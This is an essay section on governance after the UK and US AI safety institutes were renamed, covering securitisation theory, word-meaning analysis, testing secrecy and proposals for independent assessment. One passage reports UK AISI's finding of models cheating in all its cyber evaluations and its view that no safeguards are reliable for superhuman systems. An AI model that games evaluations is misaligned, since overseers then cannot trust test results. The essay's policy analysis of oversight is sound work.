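Kyle's announcement sounds like a securitizing move, but the exceptional measures that securitization theory predicts did not follow. He made the announcement at a security conference and spoke of people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values and way of life", yet he asked for no exceptional powers and promised that the work would not change. The institute's most sensitive tests were already secret.

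The American renaming fits the theory even less well. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for regulation, which is close to the opposite of a securitizing speech, but he also told the centre to assess "adversary" AI systems. The measures that look exceptional came a year later, after Mythos had shown what a model could do to computer networks. In the theory's terms, the audience was ready by 2026 to accept that the threat was real. The theory doesn't settle whether the audience was right, which depends on test results that the government has mostly kept private.

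AI researchers described AI as a threat to survival before ministers did. In 2023 many of them signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as a threat-based text that treats humanity as the thing to protect. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, discusses a later example, the *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI-safety advocate Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. It proposes deterrence between states, modelled on nuclear strategy, to stop anyone from building a destabilising superintelligence. Leicht objects to commentators who treat AI's move into national security as inevitable. Some safety researchers who now dislike the security agencies' role had helped make the case for it.

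A security approach can still have good effects. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that makes its developers limit what models can do in biology. Even if it acts only to protect itself, other countries become safer too. The effects are bad when states care mainly about beating a rival, because they then have reasons to militarise the technology and take fewer precautions. UK AISI's tests for biological misuse are protective. CAISI's reports on how far Chinese models trail American ones serve competition between states, though they also warn users of security flaws. The two scholars prefer managing risks within ordinary policy to naming enemies.

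#### What "safety" means in different countries

The argument about names is partly peculiar to English. The Center for AI Policy pointed out that Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tested how far governments mean the same thing by such words. They took official texts on AI from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025 and recorded which words appeared within 15 words of each other. They then scored each pair with normalised pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

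NPMI(*x*, *y*) = ln [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / ( *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*) ) ] / ( −ln *p*(*x*, *y*) )

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of text windows containing word *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share containing both words. A score of 0 means the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always occur together.

In the American texts, "safety" was closest to "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). In the European texts it was closest to "health" (0.52), and in the Chinese texts *anquan* was closest to "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang concluded that the three governments regulate different things under one word.

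The American texts they studied include Biden's executive order, which Trump rescinded, and they did not study Britain, so the results cannot show whether renaming the institutes changed what officials meant. The results do help explain why the international network of institutes found it easier to agree on "measurement" than on "safety", "security" or "standards".

#### Testing as a security routine

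In *Security practices in AI development* (2025), Spelda applies Bigo's idea to the people who test and align models. Spelda, a security studies researcher at Charles University in Prague, argues that testers promise more safety than their tools can deliver, and that their routines cover the gap much as border checks sustain claims about migration. Assessing a claim that a model is safe requires knowing how large that gap is.

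UK AISI has often described the gap itself. Its staff have written that no known safeguards are reliable for systems beyond human level, and have reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations. The institute would be unlikely to have published either if it wanted its routines to reassure people. Spelda's criticism applies better to its chemistry and biology work, where outsiders cannot measure the gap between the tests and the danger.

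### Whether the core work survived

Others thought little of importance had changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy, welcomed the creation of CAISI. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the nonprofit's president, Brad Carson, called the centre a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name", and credited support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. He praised its work on evaluations and security flaws and said lawmakers now had to give it enough resources and authority.

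Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard Kennedy School the day after the announcement, saw a continued commitment to AI standards, but with the emphasis shifted from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick said CAISI would uphold national security standards that would not limit innovators. Some people in the British cyber security industry were pleased. Suzanne Button of the software company Elastic told SC UK that the government had taken a pragmatic approach to immediate risks, though she added that safety and security had to work together.

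*Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) groups the renaming of the two institutes with the changing titles of the international AI summits, from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. It concedes that each change had its own cause, but interprets them all as a retreat from making pre-release checks for catastrophic risks the main public aim.

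This is a fair description of the official language but a poor one of the work in Britain, where UK AISI tested more models and did more research on loss of control after the renaming. In the United States, testing continued but had less influence. In July 2026, Transformer described CAISI as "sidelined" rather than under threat, because neither the companies nor other parts of the government were legally required to listen to it. Carson was therefore right that the testing would survive, but CAISI did not get the authority he asked for.

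A stronger version of the continuity argument is that a security label protects testing from politicians who dislike the word "safety". Carson did not make this claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. The US institute faced planned cuts in February 2025 and survived under a new name, but that name didn't include the word "security". UK AISI received more money in the October 2026 budget, but by then public worry about AI-assisted hacking would have helped any testing body. In Washington the same worry helped the NSA more than CAISI. Officials who regard testing as security work have a reason to give it to an agency that specialises in security.

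Members of Congress have tried to give the centre the authority it lacks. According to Transformer, the AI Security and Innovation Act would also order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and gain new powers. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the centre license independent auditors of AI models. Large developers would have to hire an auditor but could ignore its recommendations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that nothing might happen until a frightening event created a sudden demand for a stronger centre.

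### The argument over secrecy

Two months before the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, Shakeel Hashim of Transformer argued that tests meant little without the power to act on the results. He cited GPT-5.5, whose repaired cyber safeguards UK AISI had been unable to test properly. He wrote that OpenAI was "grading its own homework", almost the same phrase the Frontier AI Taskforce had used for the problem in 2023. He thought no developer should decide alone whether to release such a model.

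After the June 2026 order, critics shifted their focus to the classified process. CNAS researchers, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Senator Budd all accepted some secrecy but objected to how much there was. In October the Federation of American Scientists published the most detailed alternative, Mingyan Liu's plan for federally funded research centres to check the NSA director's judgements.

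Such centres do research for the government under long-term agreements. Besides those run by MITRE and MIT, Liu named centres at the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. She modelled her proposal on FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for federal use. Under FedRAMP, an outside body does the assessment and a government agency gives the final authorisation. Liu conceded that an extra step would take time and money, but thought this was manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department.

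The centres are independent of AI developers, but less clearly independent of the NSA, because the Defense Department would choose the assessors and the NSA is part of that department. Liu presents the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and they do help with speed and access. But an assessor that relies on the department for future contracts may hesitate to tell one of its most powerful agencies that it has drawn the line in the wrong place. The Energy Department's laboratories also have cleared staff, already belong to TRAINS and are institutionally further from the NSA.

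Liu's other proposal is that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get a model before the public does. The order contains no such criteria, so nobody can tell whether a particular company qualifies. Liu wants them based on the function an organisation performs, such as running part of the electricity grid. Early access may be a commercial advantage, so unpublished criteria invite suspicion of favouritism. Publishing them would reveal nothing about how the NSA tests models, but it would limit officials' freedom to pick partners case by case, which may be one reason to expect resistance.

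#### Why evaluators may need secret knowledge

The best defence of classified testing, separate from the fear of spreading dangerous information, is that a test score can be interpreted only in relation to a particular attacker. A model that can explain one difficult stage of making a weapon adds little danger if every group likely to try it has already mastered that stage, but the same score is alarming if that stage has held one of them back. Often only intelligence agencies know which case applies, and they may have learned it from an informant or an intercepted message that they can't reveal.

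The published 2024 US biology test did not use this knowledge, so it revealed little about weapons. In Britain, the NCSC and LASR supply some of it before UK AISI's cyber tests begin.

This defence justifies secrecy about the threats and the questions, but it does less to justify secrecy about which companies took part or how officials choose partners. Intelligence can also be wrong, and an error in the classified picture of an attacker would pass into the test unnoticed. Liu's proposal would keep the material secret but let cleared outside assessors read it and tell the agencies if they had misjudged it.

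### What researchers did

Researchers in Britain mostly seem to have kept cooperating with the institute, which gives some indication of how seriously they took their own objections. UK AISI's technical staff has roughly tripled since May 2024, and outside academics kept working with it. The 2026 persuasion experiments had eight authors, three of whom did not list the institute as an affiliation. The Alignment Project made all its grants to outside researchers after the institute dropped "safety" from its name.

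These figures give little information about the people who objected most. The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems follow their designers' intentions, so applications to it show that alignment researchers were willing to take the institute's money. Before the renaming, the institute had also invited grant applications on social bias. If it no longer funded that subject, researchers in the field had no way to show whether they would still work with it. Staff totals can also rise while people who disagree with the new direction leave.

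Vetting may have limited who can work at the UK institute more than its new name has. The long residence requirement for its chemical and biological team rules out many foreign scientists, whatever they think of the name. Jade Leung's departure, the best-known recent one, doesn't look like a protest, since she stayed on as vice-chair.

In the United States, the government did more than researchers to weaken cooperation. Kelly had left before the renaming, but Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still at CAISI in July 2026. Transformer described him as its "head of AI safety", a title still in use after the renaming, and ranked the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

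CAISI's recruitment from AI companies went badly, as Collin Burns's removal showed. In July 2026 Transformer attributed the decision to the White House, but it had first reported, citing the Daily Signal, that the Commerce Department changed its mind while he was still completing the formalities. Either version would make another researcher from an AI company think carefully before accepting a job there. Transformer argued that a law defining CAISI's duties might attract more talent because staff could expect the centre to last.

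The publicity rules of NIST's consortium may also discourage outside organisations. A university lawyer could object to the rules without having any view on AI safety.

The US institute withdrew further from international work than its British counterpart. According to Rachovitsa, it took no part in the international network's second and third joint testing exercises, while UK AISI helped to lead both. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* concluded that the network's coordinating role was becoming nominal. That is too strong, because the members later agreed on practices for automated tests, which NIST also published.

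### Where the two communities agree

Researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic risk have often treated each other as rivals for attention. Khlaaf and Myers West regard talk of existential risk as part of the problem, whereas the Center for AI Policy considered the case for preventing bias debatable, unlike the case for preventing malfunction. Their positions on the institutes are closer than these differences suggest.

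Neither side denies that governments should test AI for security risks. Birtwistle called this an essential duty, and Khlaaf welcomed the prospect. Both sides also object to a remit that covers only deliberate misuse, since a system can discriminate, or fail in a power station, without an attacker. Alignment researchers could make the same complaint as Rachovitsa about "demonstrable risks", since nobody can demonstrate loss of control in advance without studying it.

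They also agree that companies should not judge their own products. Khlaaf wants evaluation insulated from industry partnerships, Liu wants assessors who are not paid by developers, and Hashim wants someone other than the developer to decide whether to release a model. Khlaaf expects industry to lower the standard for military systems, while Hashim fears that a company under commercial pressure will release a model whose safeguards don't work.

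Several researchers also want the institutes to have a legal basis. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the lack of legislation weakens the British institute's legitimacy, and Transformer wants Congress to write CAISI's duties into law. They would probably disagree about what such a law should cover, because it would have to list the risks that the institutes must study. An AI-safety group would put loss of control near the top. The Ada Lovelace Institute would ask for bias, a subject that American politicians dispute and British ministers have already assigned to another body.
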